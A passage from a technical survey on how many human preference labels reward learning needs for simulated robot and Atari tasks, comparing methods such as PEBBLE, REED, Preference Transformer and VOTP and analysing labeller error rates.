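On the robot-arm tasks it is less clear what produces the gains. REED needs a slightly different reward network, which processes the state and the action separately before combining them. Metcalf and colleagues also tested this network without the prediction task:

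| Task and method | 2,500 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button Press, PEBBLE | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| Button Press, new network only | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Button Press, contrastive REED | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Sweep Into, PEBBLE | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.53 |
| Sweep Into, new network only | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Sweep Into, contrastive REED | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.50 |

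The new network alone scored at least as high as REED in every case except Sweep Into at 10,000 labels. Metcalf and colleagues conclude that the network makes no meaningful difference. Their conclusion holds for walking, where the network alone scored 0.68 on Walker with 500 labels, below PEBBLE's 0.74. But on the arm tasks, most of the improvement over PEBBLE seems to come from the network.

The Button Press budgets may also be overstated. The listed settings are 500,000 steps per run, with a session of 100 labels every 5,000 steps. That allows about 100 sessions, or 10,000 labels. If the settings are listed correctly, runs with a stated budget of 20,000 labels used about half of it.

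### The cost of learning from images

The experiments of 2017 and 2018 left open how much harder it is to learn a reward from images. Metcalf and colleagues trained the same three tasks from images and from positions and velocities, with these scores at 500 labels:

| Task | PEBBLE, positions and velocities | PEBBLE, images | Contrastive REED, positions and velocities | Contrastive REED, images |
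|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.90 | 0.58 |
| Quadruped | 0.56 | 0.23 | 1.10 | 0.73 |
| Cheetah | 0.86 | 0.02 | 0.94 | 0.23 |

PEBBLE lost most of its return when it worked from images, and doubling the labels from 500 to 1,000 did not help on Walker. REED recovered much of the loss on Walker and Quadruped. REED scored 0.28 on Walker from images with 50 labels, more than PEBBLE did with 1,000.

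A control experiment suggests that learning how the robot moves matters more than having a second training task. A network trained instead to recognise altered copies of the same image scored 0.06 on Walker with 50 labels, no better than PEBBLE, and 0.46 with 1,000. For a small study, the simplest way to save labels is still to give the reward model positions and velocities if the simulator provides them, and the rater can watch video either way.

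### Why these scores understate the final policy

These scores are averages over training, so they include the period when labels are still being collected and are usually lower than the final policy's normalised return. In the Walker experiments, labels were collected in ten equal sessions, 20,000 steps apart, so labelling continued for roughly the first 200,000 of 500,000 steps. A policy can score above 1, as on Quadruped, by learning faster than the reference, even if both end at the same level.

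With 10,000 labels on Sweep Into, PEBBLE scores 0.28 in the comparison by Metcalf and colleagues and reaches a final success rate of 0.80 in the paper by Liang and colleagues. Other settings may differ between the two papers, but much of the gap probably arises because the first score is an average over training and the second is measured at the end.

The reference policy also affects the scores. In the appendix, the rebuilt 2017 method scores 0.51 on Walker with 50 labels, and PEBBLE scores 0.21. This doesn't make the older method better, because its reference is presumably PPO trained on the true reward, which learns more slowly than SAC and so is easier to keep up with.

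The *B-Pref* scores, taken at convergence, also leave out the best and worst quarter of runs, because Lee and colleagues used the interquartile mean of ten runs. One complete failure in ten would not lower this measure, but it would lower an ordinary average by a tenth. That failure matters to a researcher who plans to train only one or two policies.

Failed runs also make small differences between methods hard to interpret. On Sweep Into with 10,000 labels, Liang and colleagues report a final success rate of 1.0 for RUNE and 0.8 for PEBBLE, with five runs each and a standard deviation of 0.4 for PEBBLE. Four perfect runs and one complete failure would give exactly PEBBLE's mean and standard deviation, so a single run may account for the whole difference. If the methods were equally good, a single failure among the ten runs would be PEBBLE's half the time. On the door-opening task, both methods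 reached 1.0 with 4,000 labels, while RUNE reached 1.0 and PEBBLE 0.9 with 2,000. Metcalf and colleagues also found no consistent advantage for RUNE, which did much better than PEBBLE on Quadruped with 500 labels but worse on Cheetah and Button Press.

### Choosing which pairs to label

Most of these methods, like that of Christiano and colleagues, select the pairs to label from a larger random batch. In *B-Pref*, Lee and colleagues compared several ways of doing this with PEBBLE on Quadruped, with budgets of 1,000 and 2,000 labels:

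- disagreement sampling picks pairs on which the networks in the ensemble give the most different predictions;
- entropy sampling picks pairs for which a single network's predicted probability is closest to one half;
- coverage sampling picks pairs that are as different from one another as possible;
- hybrid sampling filters by disagreement or entropy first and then by coverage.

Disagreement and entropy sampling produced the highest returns. Coverage sampling did no better than random choice and took longer to compute.

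The advantage of choosing pairs by disagreement or entropy depends on the task. In the PEBBLE paper, Lee and colleagues found that both methods helped on Quadruped but not on Walker or Cheetah. On the arm tasks, both methods made little difference for closing a drawer or opening a window but generally helped on the harder ones. Lee and colleagues compare the lack of a gain on the easier tasks with Ibarz and colleagues' finding that selecting pairs by disagreement did not beat random choice on Atari. One plausible reason is that almost any pair is informative enough on an easy task.

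Selecting uncertain pairs can also give the rater more pairs that are nearly equal. When the simulated labeller in *B-Pref* could declare ties, disagreement and entropy sampling produced more ties than the other schemes but still led to higher returns. A program can compare two nearly equal clips without effort or error, but a person may find them slow and difficult to judge, so the gain on Quadruped may be smaller with human raters. Since an ensemble takes little compute to train, a sensible compromise is to select some pairs by disagreement and the rest at random. The random pairs also show how often raters declare ties or skip when pairs aren't chosen for uncertainty.

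### When to ask, and how long the clips should be

The timing of the labels seems to matter less than their selection, as long as they keep arriving during training. In *B-Pref*, Lee and colleagues compared three schedules with the same total budget. One used the same number of labels in every session, one began with twice as many and then decreased the number, and one began with half as many and then increased it. Neither changing schedule brought a large gain in most environments. This is consistent with the poor results that Christiano and colleagues got when they collected every label before training, because all three schedules in *B-Pref* covered new behaviour as the policy improved.

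A small study can therefore choose a schedule that suits its raters. In their 500-label experiments, Metcalf and colleagues used ten sessions of 50 labels. At five seconds per label, each session takes about four minutes. The simulator then has to run for 20,000 to 30,000 steps before the next session.

Clip length has a larger effect. On Quadruped, PEBBLE learned better from comparisons of longer segments than from comparisons of single steps, which Lee and colleagues attribute to the extra context. A single step shows the position of the legs but not whether the robot is about to fall. This fits the 2017 finding that longer clips are more informative per label, though they take a person longer to judge.

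The later experiments mostly used segments of 50 steps for walking and running. For the arm tasks, the PEBBLE paper used 10 steps and *B-Pref* used 25. A fixed length is convenient, but Metcalf and colleagues point out that it is harmful when the true reward is a constant penalty for each step. Every segment then has the same total reward, so a simulated labeller has no basis for preferring one. Tasks that reward finishing quickly therefore need segments of different lengths, or segments that run to the end of the episode.

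### What PEBBLE achieved with human labels

The PEBBLE paper also includes a few experiments in which people gave the labels. The raters watched one-second clips and needed at most an hour per behaviour:

| Behaviour | Human queries |
|---|---|
| A cart swings a pole | 50 |
| Hopper does a backflip | 50 |
| Quadruped waves a front leg | 200 |
| Walker walks on both legs | 200 |

In the Walker experiment, an agent trained on the benchmark's reward reached the maximum score while walking on one leg. The team used 200 queries to get it to walk on both.

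The 50 labels used for the backflip are one-eighteenth of the 900 queries Christiano and colleagues used for it in 2017, and would take about four minutes to give at five seconds each. However, as in 2017, the authors gave the labels themselves and reported only one label count per behaviour, so the ratio is not a measured reduction in the labels needed. The experiments show that 50 to 200 well-informed judgements can be enough for a clearly visible behaviour, but the authors report no success rate over repeated runs.

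### Reusing a reward model

These label counts are for a single training run. Each policy produces its own clips and receives its own labels, so ten runs with 500 labels each use 5,000 labels. A study with human raters that uses five runs to measure the variation between them would need five sets of labels, or a way to share labels across runs.

One way to reduce the number of labels is to train several policies on the same finished reward model. Metcalf and colleagues tested this by freezing a learned reward model and training a new SAC policy on it from scratch. On Walker, the new policy usually did slightly worse than the one trained alongside the reward model, which suggests that the reward model had overfitted to the first policy's behaviour. On Quadruped, reward models that REED had trained on more than 200 labels gave better results with the new policy than with the first, and the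 new policy learned faster than it did on the true reward. Sharing a reward model only measures how much policies vary for one set of labels. To report how much the result would change with different labels, a study still needs to collect at least two sets.

A reward model can also be pretrained on comparisons from earlier tasks. If it has already learned from other arm tasks how the gripper, an object and a target relate, a few new labels may be enough to adapt it to the next task. The budgets in this section don't include this saving, because the reward models learned each task from scratch. The earlier labels take no extra work if a program can supply them or a previous project has already collected them, but a researcher who must first collect thousands of labels on other tasks will save time only if many new tasks follow.

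## How many labels are needed when the episodes are recorded in advance?

For simulated walking and hopping robots, 50 to 100 labels on recorded episodes can be enough to match training on the true reward. Simulated robot-arm tasks need about 1,000. Both figures apply to policies that learn only from the recordings. On some recordings, a policy does well with no labels. A policy that practises in the simulator can do much worse if all its labels come from old clips.

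Many small studies label a fixed pool of episodes once because raters can then work at any time, two people can judge the same pairs, and every training run can use the same labels. But unlike labels collected during training, these don't cover the new policy's behaviour, so raters can't mark down a bad habit when it appears, and the reward model has to extrapolate from older clips.

### Practising in the simulator with early labels only

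Christiano and colleagues tested the effect of collecting every label at the start of training in an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a method to see how much it contributes. The labels apparently came from clips of an untrained policy, which was then trained as usual. The robot tasks used 700 simulated labels and five runs. The Atari games used 5,000 labels, against 5,500 for the full method, and three runs. The results were poor, and because the label budgets were almost equal, the cause was the timing of the labels.

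In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of moves. An untrained player misses most balls and rarely wins a point, so the reward model probably learned little from the early clips except that missing is bad. Christiano and colleagues similarly explain that as the policy improves, it reaches situations the early clips don't cover, where a reward model that has captured only part of the true reward can lead to bizarre behaviour. Another 5,000 labels on the same kind of clip would probably not have helped.

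Most small studies would have an easier problem, because recordings of players of mixed skill would also show points being won. The team did not test such a pool. A researcher who plans to train in the simulator should include recordings of skilled and half-skilled behaviour where possible, and save some labels for clips of the new policy, which may otherwise exploit the fixed reward model's errors.

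### Learning the policy from the recordings too

Offline reinforcement learning avoids the problem in a different way. It trains the policy only on recorded steps, and most algorithms penalise actions that the recordings don't contain, so the policy stays close to behaviour that the labels cover. When the reward is learned from preferences, the reward model first scores every recorded step, and the policy then trains on the scored recordings.

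Many of these experiments use D4RL, a public collection of recorded episodes. D4RL scales scores so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100. Its "medium-replay" datasets contain the experience a policy gathered while training to a moderate level of skill. Its "medium-expert" datasets are an equal mix of episodes from a partly trained policy and an expert.

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, published human labels for several D4RL datasets, and later papers have reused them. Domain experts judged 500 pairs for each of the Hopper and Walker replay datasets and 100 for each of the medium-expert ones. The team used these labels to compare two kinds of reward model. Unlike the standard kind, which simply sums separate scores for each step, Preference Transformer takes the preceding steps into account and learns a weight for each step, so that a moment when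 the robot nearly falls can count for more than the rest of the clip. The policies all trained with implicit Q-learning (IQL), an offline algorithm that imitates the recorded actions but gives more weight to those that lead to more reward than expected. These are the average scores and standard deviations over eight runs:

| Dataset | Human labels | True reward | Standard reward model | Preference Transformer |
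|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium-replay | 500 | 83 ± 16 | 12 ± 30 | 85 ± 4 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 100 | 74 ± 41 | 58 ± 24 | 69 ± 34 |
| Walker, medium-replay | 500 | 73 ± 8 | 72 ± 2 | 71 ± 10 |
| Walker, medium-expert | 100 | 108 ± 2 | 108 ± 4 | 110 ± 0 |

Averaged over the four datasets, Preference Transformer reached 99% of the score obtained with the true reward, and the standard model reached 74%. The difference comes entirely from Hopper. On the Hopper replay dataset, the same 500 labels led to a score of 85 with Preference Transformer and 12 with the standard model, so a label count means little unless you know which reward model was trained on the labels.

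Kim and colleagues also tested Preference Transformer on robot-arm tasks and on AntMaze, in which a four-legged robot finds its way through a maze. It averaged 75 on the robot-arm tasks, against 79 with the true reward, and 49 on AntMaze, against 59. The maze results need some caution. Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz (2025) left AntMaze out of their experiments in *Similarity as Reward Alignment* because another team had reported a critical bug.

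The Walker medium-expert row is also suspicious, but because its three scores are nearly the same. Perhaps 100 labels were enough, or perhaps the policy would have scored about 108 with almost any reward.

### How well a policy does with a useless reward

Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) tested that possibility in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They replaced the true rewards in the recordings with zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the true rewards multiplied by −1. On Hopper, the offline algorithm ATAC often did much better with these rewards than plain imitation of the recordings did, and sometimes better than it did with the true reward. The team found the effect with several algorithms on dozens of datasets.

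They explain it with a small grid world in which an agent should reach a key and avoid lava. The recordings stop early when the agent touches lava, while an agent that reaches the key can stay there. The offline algorithm is pessimistic, meaning that it assumes a bad outcome wherever the recordings give out. It therefore prefers routes that the recordings follow for a long time, and these lead to the key. All three wrong rewards produced the same successful policy, while imitation failed. In general, Li and colleagues show that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves

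$$\max_{\pi} V_{\tilde r}(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_{c}(\pi) \le 0$$

Here $V_{\tilde r}$ is the discounted total of whatever reward the algorithm receives, right or wrong, and $V_c$ is the discounted total of a cost of 1 for each step outside the recordings and 0 for each step inside them. If every policy that satisfies the constraint is good, the choice of reward hardly matters. Broader recordings allow a better policy when the algorithm receives the true reward, but they also allow a worse one when the reward is wrong.

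The effect is weaker with IQL, which most studies of offline preferences use. Luu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, ran the same test on four D4RL datasets and four robot-arm tasks from Meta-World. The arm scores are success rates in per cent, and each number is an average of five runs:

| Dataset | Imitation | Zero reward | Random reward | Negated reward | True reward |
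|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium-replay | 33.7 | 28.0 | 48.2 | 0.6 | 87.5 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.8 | 16.8 | 104.5 |
| Walker, medium-replay | 19.2 | 19.4 | 47.3 | 0.1 | 72.6 |
| Walker, medium-expert | 100.4 | 100.7 | 69.7 | 20.9 | 109.9 |
| Door Open | 57.5 | 59.6 | 52.0 | 39.0 | 79.2 |
| Drawer Open | 61.5 | 61.0 | 59.8 | 46.8 | 83.2 |
| Plate Slide | 39.1 | 38.4 | 34.0 | 24.0 | 56.0 |
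| Sweep Into | 49.3 | 46.6 | 48.8 | 27.0 | 65.6 |

With zero reward, IQL weights all recorded actions equally, which amounts to imitation, so the two columns nearly agree. Random rewards beat imitation on three of the four D4RL datasets, plausibly because they average 0.5 per step, so a robot that stays upright longer collects more reward.

The objection therefore holds for Walker medium-expert, where a policy scores 100 without any labels and the true reward adds only 9 points, so a label study on this dataset can show very little. The true reward adds 25 to 39 points to the best score without it on the other three D4RL datasets, and 16 to 22 points on the arm tasks. Labels can improve scores there, though by less than one would expect from the raw scores.

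The baseline also differs between papers. With the true reward, IQL scored 105 on Hopper medium-expert in this experiment, 81 in Rajaram and colleagues' experiment and 74 in Kim and colleagues' experiment. A study should therefore run its own baselines, which take computing time but no rater time.

Rajaram and colleagues provide the clearest case of a good policy from a poor reward model. They flipped some of the human labels for Walker medium-expert, trained Preference Transformer on the result, and measured how closely its scores followed the true reward from step to step:

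| Labels flipped | Correlation with true reward | Policy's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 109.7 |
| 10% | 0.33 | 109.9 |
| 20% | 0.11 | 109.4 |
| 40% | −0.14 | 93.7 |

The reward model's per-step correlation with the true reward fell from 0.50 to 0.11 before the policy's score changed at all. Per-step correlation is a strict test for a model that also uses the preceding steps, but a drop this large is hard to dismiss. A researcher who looked only at the policy's score would conclude that the labels were fine.

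A simple correction is to measure how much of the available improvement the labels produce:

$$g = \frac{S_{\text{labels}} - S_{\text{none}}}{S_{\text{true}} - S_{\text{none}}}$$

$S_{\text{none}}$ is the best score without labels, from imitation or from a zero or random reward, and $S_{\text{true}}$ is the score with the true reward. If $g$ is 0, the labels added nothing, and if it is 1, they were as good as the true reward. When the two scores are close, as on Walker medium-expert, $g$ is too noisy to be useful.

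### From 50,000 labels to 500

Kang, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reward*, introduced OPPO, a method that learns from preferences without a separate reward model. One network summarises each recorded episode as a list of numbers, and the policy learns to reproduce an episode when it receives that summary. The labels then locate an ideal summary, close to those of preferred episodes and far from the others, and the policy acts on it. The team varied the number of simulated labels on three Hopper datasets, with these scores:

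| Dataset | Imitation | 500 labels | 1,000 labels | 50,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-expert | 79.6 | 104.9 | 102.9 | 108.0 |
| Medium | 63.9 | 77.5 | 90.8 | 86.3 |
| Medium-replay | 27.6 | 68.5 | 60.4 | 88.9 |
| Sum | 171.1 | 250.9 | 254.2 | 283.1 |

The summed score falls by 11% when the budget shrinks from 50,000 labels to 500, and Kang and colleagues conclude that OPPO is robust to the amount of feedback. But imitation accounts for 171 of the 283 points. Decision Transformer, which has a similar policy network, reached 275.4 with the true reward. With imitation and Decision Transformer as the baselines, $g$ is 1.07 for 50,000 labels, 0.80 for 1,000 and 0.77 for 500. The smaller budgets still do well, but they lose more than a quarter of the improvement over imitation that 50,000 labels gave.

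Most of the loss is on the replay dataset, which has the most room for improvement. There $g$ drops from 1.02 to 0.54 with 1,000 labels and 0.68 with 500. The higher value for fewer labels is probably noise, since the three runs with 500 labels had a standard deviation of 23 points. On medium-expert data the policy does well almost regardless of the labels. The trained policy still scored 79 when the team gave it the summary of the worst episode in the dataset instead of the ideal one.

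The number of labels may not explain the whole drop on the replay data. OPPO scored 93.1 on this dataset with 500 human labels from Kim and colleagues, higher than with 50,000 simulated ones. Luu and colleagues also found that simulated labels worked poorly on this dataset with the methods they compared, even in large numbers, and used the human labels instead. The cause is unclear, but the simulated curve may overstate how many human labels Hopper needs.

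### Ten labels and a video network

The estimates of 50 to 100 labels for D4RL and about 1,000 for Meta-World come from Luu and colleagues, who varied the number of labels for a standard reward model combined with IQL. Their own method, Video-based Optimal Transport Preference (VOTP), uses ten labelled pairs to label thousands of others automatically.

A network trained on videos of everyday human activities first turns each clip into a list of numbers, so that similar movements have similar lists. Optimal transport, a technique for matching two collections at the lowest total cost, then pairs the unlabelled clips with the labelled ones. Suppose a rater preferred clip B to clip A, and the system needs a label for clips X and Y. The matching assigns a total weight of 1 across the four combinations, for example 0.4 each to A–X and B–Y and 0.1 each to A–Y and B–X. The evidence that Y is better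 is the product of the weights that match the pairs in order, minus the product for the reverse order:

$$0.4 \times 0.4 - 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.15$$

The largest possible value is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the normalised score is 0.6. If the score exceeds a threshold, the system adds "Y is better" to the training data as a pseudo-label; otherwise it discards the pair. With ten labelled pairs, the system sums this evidence over all of them. The reward model then trains on the ten real labels and the pseudo-labels, which are drawn from 10,000 unlabelled pairs for D4RL and 50,000 for Meta-World.

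The results below use human labels for Hopper medium-replay and simulated labels for everything else. The values of $g$ use the baselines in the earlier table.

| Dataset | Ten labels only | VOTP | $g$ for VOTP | Pseudo-label accuracy | VOTP, human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium-replay | 36.5 | – | 1.09 | – | 91.1 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 89.1 | 105.7 | 1.03 | 90.3% | 109.3 |
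| Walker, medium-replay | 32.4 | 66.3 | 0.75 | 98.8% | 59.4 |
| Walker, medium-expert | 103.4 | 108.1 | 0.80 | 93.6% | 90.8 |
| Door Open | 36.8 | 84.0 | 1.24 | 93.1% | 85.6 |
| Drawer Open | 36.0 | 71.2 | 0.45 | 97.4% | 70.4 |
| Plate Slide | 15.2 | 57.6 | 1.09 | 95.2% | 55.9 |
| Sweep Into | 36.0 | 57.6 | 0.51 | 67.0% | 56.8 |

With ten labels and no pseudo-labels, all four success rates on the arm tasks were lower than with zero reward, and three were lower even than with the negated reward. A reward model trained on too few labels steers the policy towards the wrong actions, so a researcher with only ten labels for an arm task would do better to ignore them and imitate the recorded episodes. Pseudo-labels don't always help. SURF, which takes them from the reward model, raised the average on the arm tasks from 31 to 51 but cut the score on Hopper medium-replay from 36.5 to 9.3, probably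 because the reward model trained on its own wrong labels.

VOTP does much better, but its return can be respectable even when its labels are poor. On Sweep Into, a third of its pseudo-labels were wrong, yet its success rate was 88% of the rate with the true reward. Imitation alone reaches 49.3%, so the labels supplied only about half of the possible improvement. The Drawer Open results show that accurate pseudo-labels don't guarantee a large gain either.

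Plate Slide and Sweep Into probably have the same score of 57.6 by coincidence, not because of a copying error. Both scores appear in three separate tables and agree with the published averages. Each success rate comes from five runs of 25 test episodes, so it can change only in steps of 0.8 points, and 57.6% is exactly 72 successes out of 125. The standard deviation for Sweep Into does seem to be wrong in one table, where it is 5.4 instead of the 7.4 in the other two.

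Across the seven datasets labelled both ways, VOTP averaged 78.6 with simulated labels and 75.5 with human ones. Four people without a robotics background gave the human labels for the arm tasks, where the two kinds of label produced scores less than 2 points apart, well within the variation between runs. The largest drop was on Walker medium-expert, where the policy trained with human labels scored 90.8, less than imitation learning scored without any labels.

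A small study may also find it hard to choose VOTP's threshold for keeping a pseudo-label. The threshold ranged from 0.15 to 0.45 depending on the task, and a higher value gives more accurate labels but fewer of them. Luu and colleagues could compare thresholds by the policy's true return, which a study without a reward function cannot do.

VOTP was also tested on a real robot arm, with 40 to 50 recorded attempts per task, about half of them successful. With five labels, it lifted a banana in eight of ten trials, and with ten labels, it opened a drawer in seven of ten. Training on the same labels without pseudo-labels gave five successes on each task, and imitation gave two with the banana and four with the drawer. Ten trials are too few to separate seven successes from five. A fixed pool of episodes makes most sense for this kind of project, since a person has to spend time recording each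 new episode as well as labelling.

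## How many more labels do human raters require than a simulated labeller?

Human raters usually need to give between one and two times as many labels as an error-free simulated labeller to train an equally good policy. This range is rough because it comes mainly from experiments with a single human run per task. Raters can need far more labels when they often can't tell which of two clips is better. If they reward something other than the score the study measures, extra labels may not help.

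### Human and simulated labels on the same tasks

Christiano and colleagues trained on 700 human labels for each robot task and compared the results with runs on 350, 700 and 1,400 simulated labels. Depending on the task, matching the simulated labels took between one and two times as many human labels. On most Atari games, 5,500 human labels did about as well as the same number of simulated labels or slightly worse. They often did about as well as 40% fewer simulated labels, which implies that human raters require about 1.7 times as many labels (1/0.6).

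These factors depend heavily on which budgets the team tested. The smallest simulated budget for robots was 350 labels, half of 700, and the 3,300 simulated labels for Atari are exactly 40% fewer than 5,500. A human run could be matched only to one of the tested budgets, so the true factor could be somewhat higher or lower. The Atari comparison is especially weak because simulated labels led to the same score at 3,300 and 5,500 in four of the six games for which Ibarz and colleagues list the 2017 scores. A human run that matched one budget on those games also matched the other, unless the policy learned at different speeds with the two budgets.

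Chance adds more uncertainty, because each human result is a single run. If single runs have standard deviation $s$, the difference between one human run and the average of five simulated robot runs has a standard error of

$$s\sqrt{1+\tfrac{1}{5}} \approx 1.1\,s$$

Even if human and simulated labels were equally good, the human run would fall at least one standard deviation below the simulated average about 18% of the time, assuming normally distributed returns.

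The raters also differed between tasks. Contractors who knew neither the robots nor the algorithm labelled six of the eight robot tasks, but an author labelled Reacher (the arm task) and Cheetah because time was short. An author is probably a better rater than a volunteer. On Hopper, progress was irregular because one contractor didn't keep to the labelling schedule.

Christiano and colleagues suggest three reasons why human labels did worse than simulated ones on Atari: contractors made mistakes, different contractors judged the same run inconsistently, and they worked at an uneven pace, which concentrated the labels on a narrow range of behaviour. A small study can largely avoid the uneven pace by fixing the number of labels per session. On Qbert, the policy trained on human labels never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

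### Where people did better than the program

On Ant, a four-legged robot, human labels clearly beat simulated ones. Raters were instructed to prefer a robot that was standing upright, and to consider speed only if both robots or neither were upright. A robot has to stand before it can run, so these labels taught the policy a useful first step. The true reward also contained a bonus for staying upright, but that bonus was less effective.

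On Enduro, the simulated labeller did not distinguish between a car that was catching up and one that was falling behind, and training on its labels led to a score of zero. Human raters tended to reward any progress towards passing, and the policy trained on their labels beat one trained with the same algorithm on the true reward.

In both cases, the raters had an advantage because they judged by a different standard. The simulated labeller counts only the reward collected within the clip, while a person can also give credit for behaviour that is likely to lead to reward. A researcher can encourage this by naming visible early steps in the instructions, as the Ant guide did, but the policy may then learn the early step and never go further.

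### When raters reward something else

Ibarz and colleagues had contractors with no experience of reinforcement learning label nine Atari games, with budgets of 3,400 and 6,800 labels. The agents had also learned from expert demonstrations. In most games, the policies did about as well as those trained on simulated labels. They did better on BeamRider, probably because the raters gave credit for useful early steps, but clearly worse on Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge.

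In Pong and Breakout, the raters cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring points. The reward model learned this preference, so dropping the ball to get an easy hit after the restart sometimes earned more predicted reward. The instructions may have contributed, because Ibarz and colleagues modelled theirs on the earlier work of Christiano and colleagues, whose Breakout guide for contractors begins with hitting the ball with the paddle. Hits are also much easier to see in a 1.7-second clip than a winning position is.

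Montezuma's Revenge has no score penalty for dying, but the raters marked down clips in which the character died, and the policy became passive. They also favoured clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. Ibarz and colleagues found that this trapped the agent in repetitive, fruitless behaviour instead of encouraging it to explore.

If raters consistently prefer the wrong thing, the reward model only learns that preference more accurately from more labels. The two kinds of problem can occur together, as in Pong, where extra human labels significantly improved the policy even though simulated feedback solved the game with very few labels.

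To tell whether raters are making random mistakes or following a different goal, a researcher can have two of them label the same sample of pairs. Random mistakes make the raters disagree with each other. If they agree with each other but not with the true reward, they are probably following a different goal, and the instructions need changing. Christiano and colleagues had their Atari contractors play each game for five minutes before labelling, which shows raters how points are scored and takes less time than 100 labels.

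Some differences between human labels and the true reward do little harm. On Qbert, the rewards predicted by the model trained on human labels didn't reflect whether the character had recoloured one block or two in a short clip. But over 1,000 steps, their total tracked the game's score about as well as the total from the model trained on simulated labels.

### How many labels random mistakes cost

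Ibarz and colleagues observed error rates of 5% to 10% among their human raters. They don't explain how they distinguished a mistake from a different view of the goal, so the rate of purely random mistakes may have been lower.

A short derivation shows what such errors cost. Suppose a rater picks the wrong side with probability $e$, whatever the pair. Write the correct answer as $y = +1$ if the left clip is better and $y = -1$ if the right clip is, and the recorded answer as $\tilde y$. On average, the recorded answer is

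$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde y \mid y] = (1-e)\,y + e\,(-y) = (1-2e)\,y$$

With an error rate of 10%, the average signal shrinks to 0.8 of its original size, because each wrong answer also cancels a right one. The random scatter in an average of $n$ answers stays at roughly $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the ratio of signal to scatter is proportional to $(1-2e)\sqrt{n}$. To restore the original ratio, a study has to multiply its number of labels by

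$$m = \frac{1}{(1-2e)^2}$$

This gives 1.23 for an error rate of 5%, 1.56 for 10% and 2.8 for 20%. At 50% the answers are random, so no number of labels is enough.

The error rate $e$ in this formula is the share of answers that are wrong. Half of all random answers are right, so the 10% rate of random answers that the two Atari teams assumed in training corresponds to $e = 0.05$.

The formula assumes that mistakes are independent and equally likely on every pair. It also assumes close comparisons, in which even careful raters would be almost evenly split. If a careful rater would pick the left clip with probability $p$, the Bradley-Terry model gives a more general multiplier, based on how much information each label carries about the difference in score:

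$$m = 1 + \frac{e(1-e)}{(1-2e)^2\,p(1-p)}$$

At $p = 0.5$ this equals the simple rule, and at any other value it is larger, so the simple rule gives a minimum. For pairs on which careful raters would split 90 to 10, the multiplier is 1.65 at a 5% error rate and 2.6 at 10%. Errors do more damage on obvious pairs because the answers would otherwise have been reliable.

Under the simple rule, an error rate of about 11% would produce the Atari factor of 1.7, which is slightly above the observed range. Inconsistent contractors and uneven labelling could explain the difference, but the 1.7 estimate is too imprecise for the difference to need a separate explanation. The error rates also come from later experiments that used a different training method.

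Ibarz and colleagues measured the effect of mistakes directly by adding errors to the simulated labels at the full budget of 6,800. Error rates of 5% to 10% had little effect in most games. By the rule, 6,800 labels with 10% errors are as useful as about 4,350 correct ones, well above the next smaller budget tested, 3,400. A study with a few hundred labels has fewer extra labels to make up for errors.

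By the same rule, 500 labels with 10% errors are as useful as 320 correct ones. The simulated curves of Metcalf and colleagues give a rough estimate of how much this would lower performance. On the Walker task, PEBBLE's normalised return would fall from 0.74 to about 0.64, if its score rises with the logarithm of the number of labels between 50 and 500. For contrastive REED, whose curve is flatter, the same calculation gives a fall from 0.90 to about 0.85. A method that needs fewer labels should therefore also lose less performance when some labels are wrong.

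Montezuma's Revenge was the exception in the experiment with added errors, as error rates of even 5% to 10% did significant damage. Rewards are rare in this game, so the mistakes have little chance to average out. When one clip in 100 contains reward, as in the earlier example, only about 135 of 6,800 random pairs differ in reward. If a rater wrongly picks a side in 5% of the ties, the training set gains about 330 false preferences, more than twice the number of real ones. The false preferences point in random directions and partly cancel, but a network can still fit some of them. It may be worth having someone check every label that indicates a reward on such tasks.

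### Simulated labellers that make mistakes

The error-prone labellers in *B-Pref* make it possible to test one kind of error at a time. Lee and colleagues trained PEBBLE and their updated version of the 2017 method on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. Both methods did fairly well when every recorded preference was correct, even if the labeller skipped pairs or declared ties. They often did poorly when the labeller flipped 10% of its answers or drew them from the Bradley-Terry probabilities. (An appendix lists the flipping rate as zero, which must be a misprint, because that labeller would be identical to the error-free one.)

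The labeller that uses Bradley-Terry probabilities picks the worse clip 27% of the time if the total rewards differ by 1, but less than 1% of the time if they differ by 5. Varying the error rate this way is more realistic than fixing it, but the rate then depends on the scale of the reward, so multiplying every reward by ten would make the same labeller far more accurate. Its results therefore can't be converted into a single human error rate.

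On Quadruped, the harder of the two walking tasks, labellers that skipped pairs or declared ties led to higher returns than the error-free labeller that always chose a side. When two clips are nearly equal, even a correct choice trains the reward model to separate their scores when there is hardly any difference to learn. A tie trains it to bring the scores together, and a skipped pair has no effect on them. A study with people should therefore offer both options, even though skipped pairs use part of the budget.

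Adjusting the training loss for mistakes doesn't recover the lost information. Lee and colleagues softened each label so that the preferred clip counted as 0.95 instead of 1. On Walker, with 500 labels and 10% of them flipped, this brought only a marginal gain. Metcalf and colleagues tested REED with the same six labellers and conclude that it also outperforms reward models without dynamics prediction when label quality is lower. This is plausible, because REED uses unlabelled experience to learn how the robot moves, and the rater's mistakes can't affect that experience.

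### Pairs that people can't judge

Raters also use up labels on pairs for which they have no clear answer. *DAPPER* (Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens with a simulated four-legged robot. Five participants each judged the same 105 pairs of videos in random order. A third video above each pair showed the target behaviour, and participants chose the robot that was closer to it or pressed "Can't decide". They were told to consider only the height and tilt of the robot's body.

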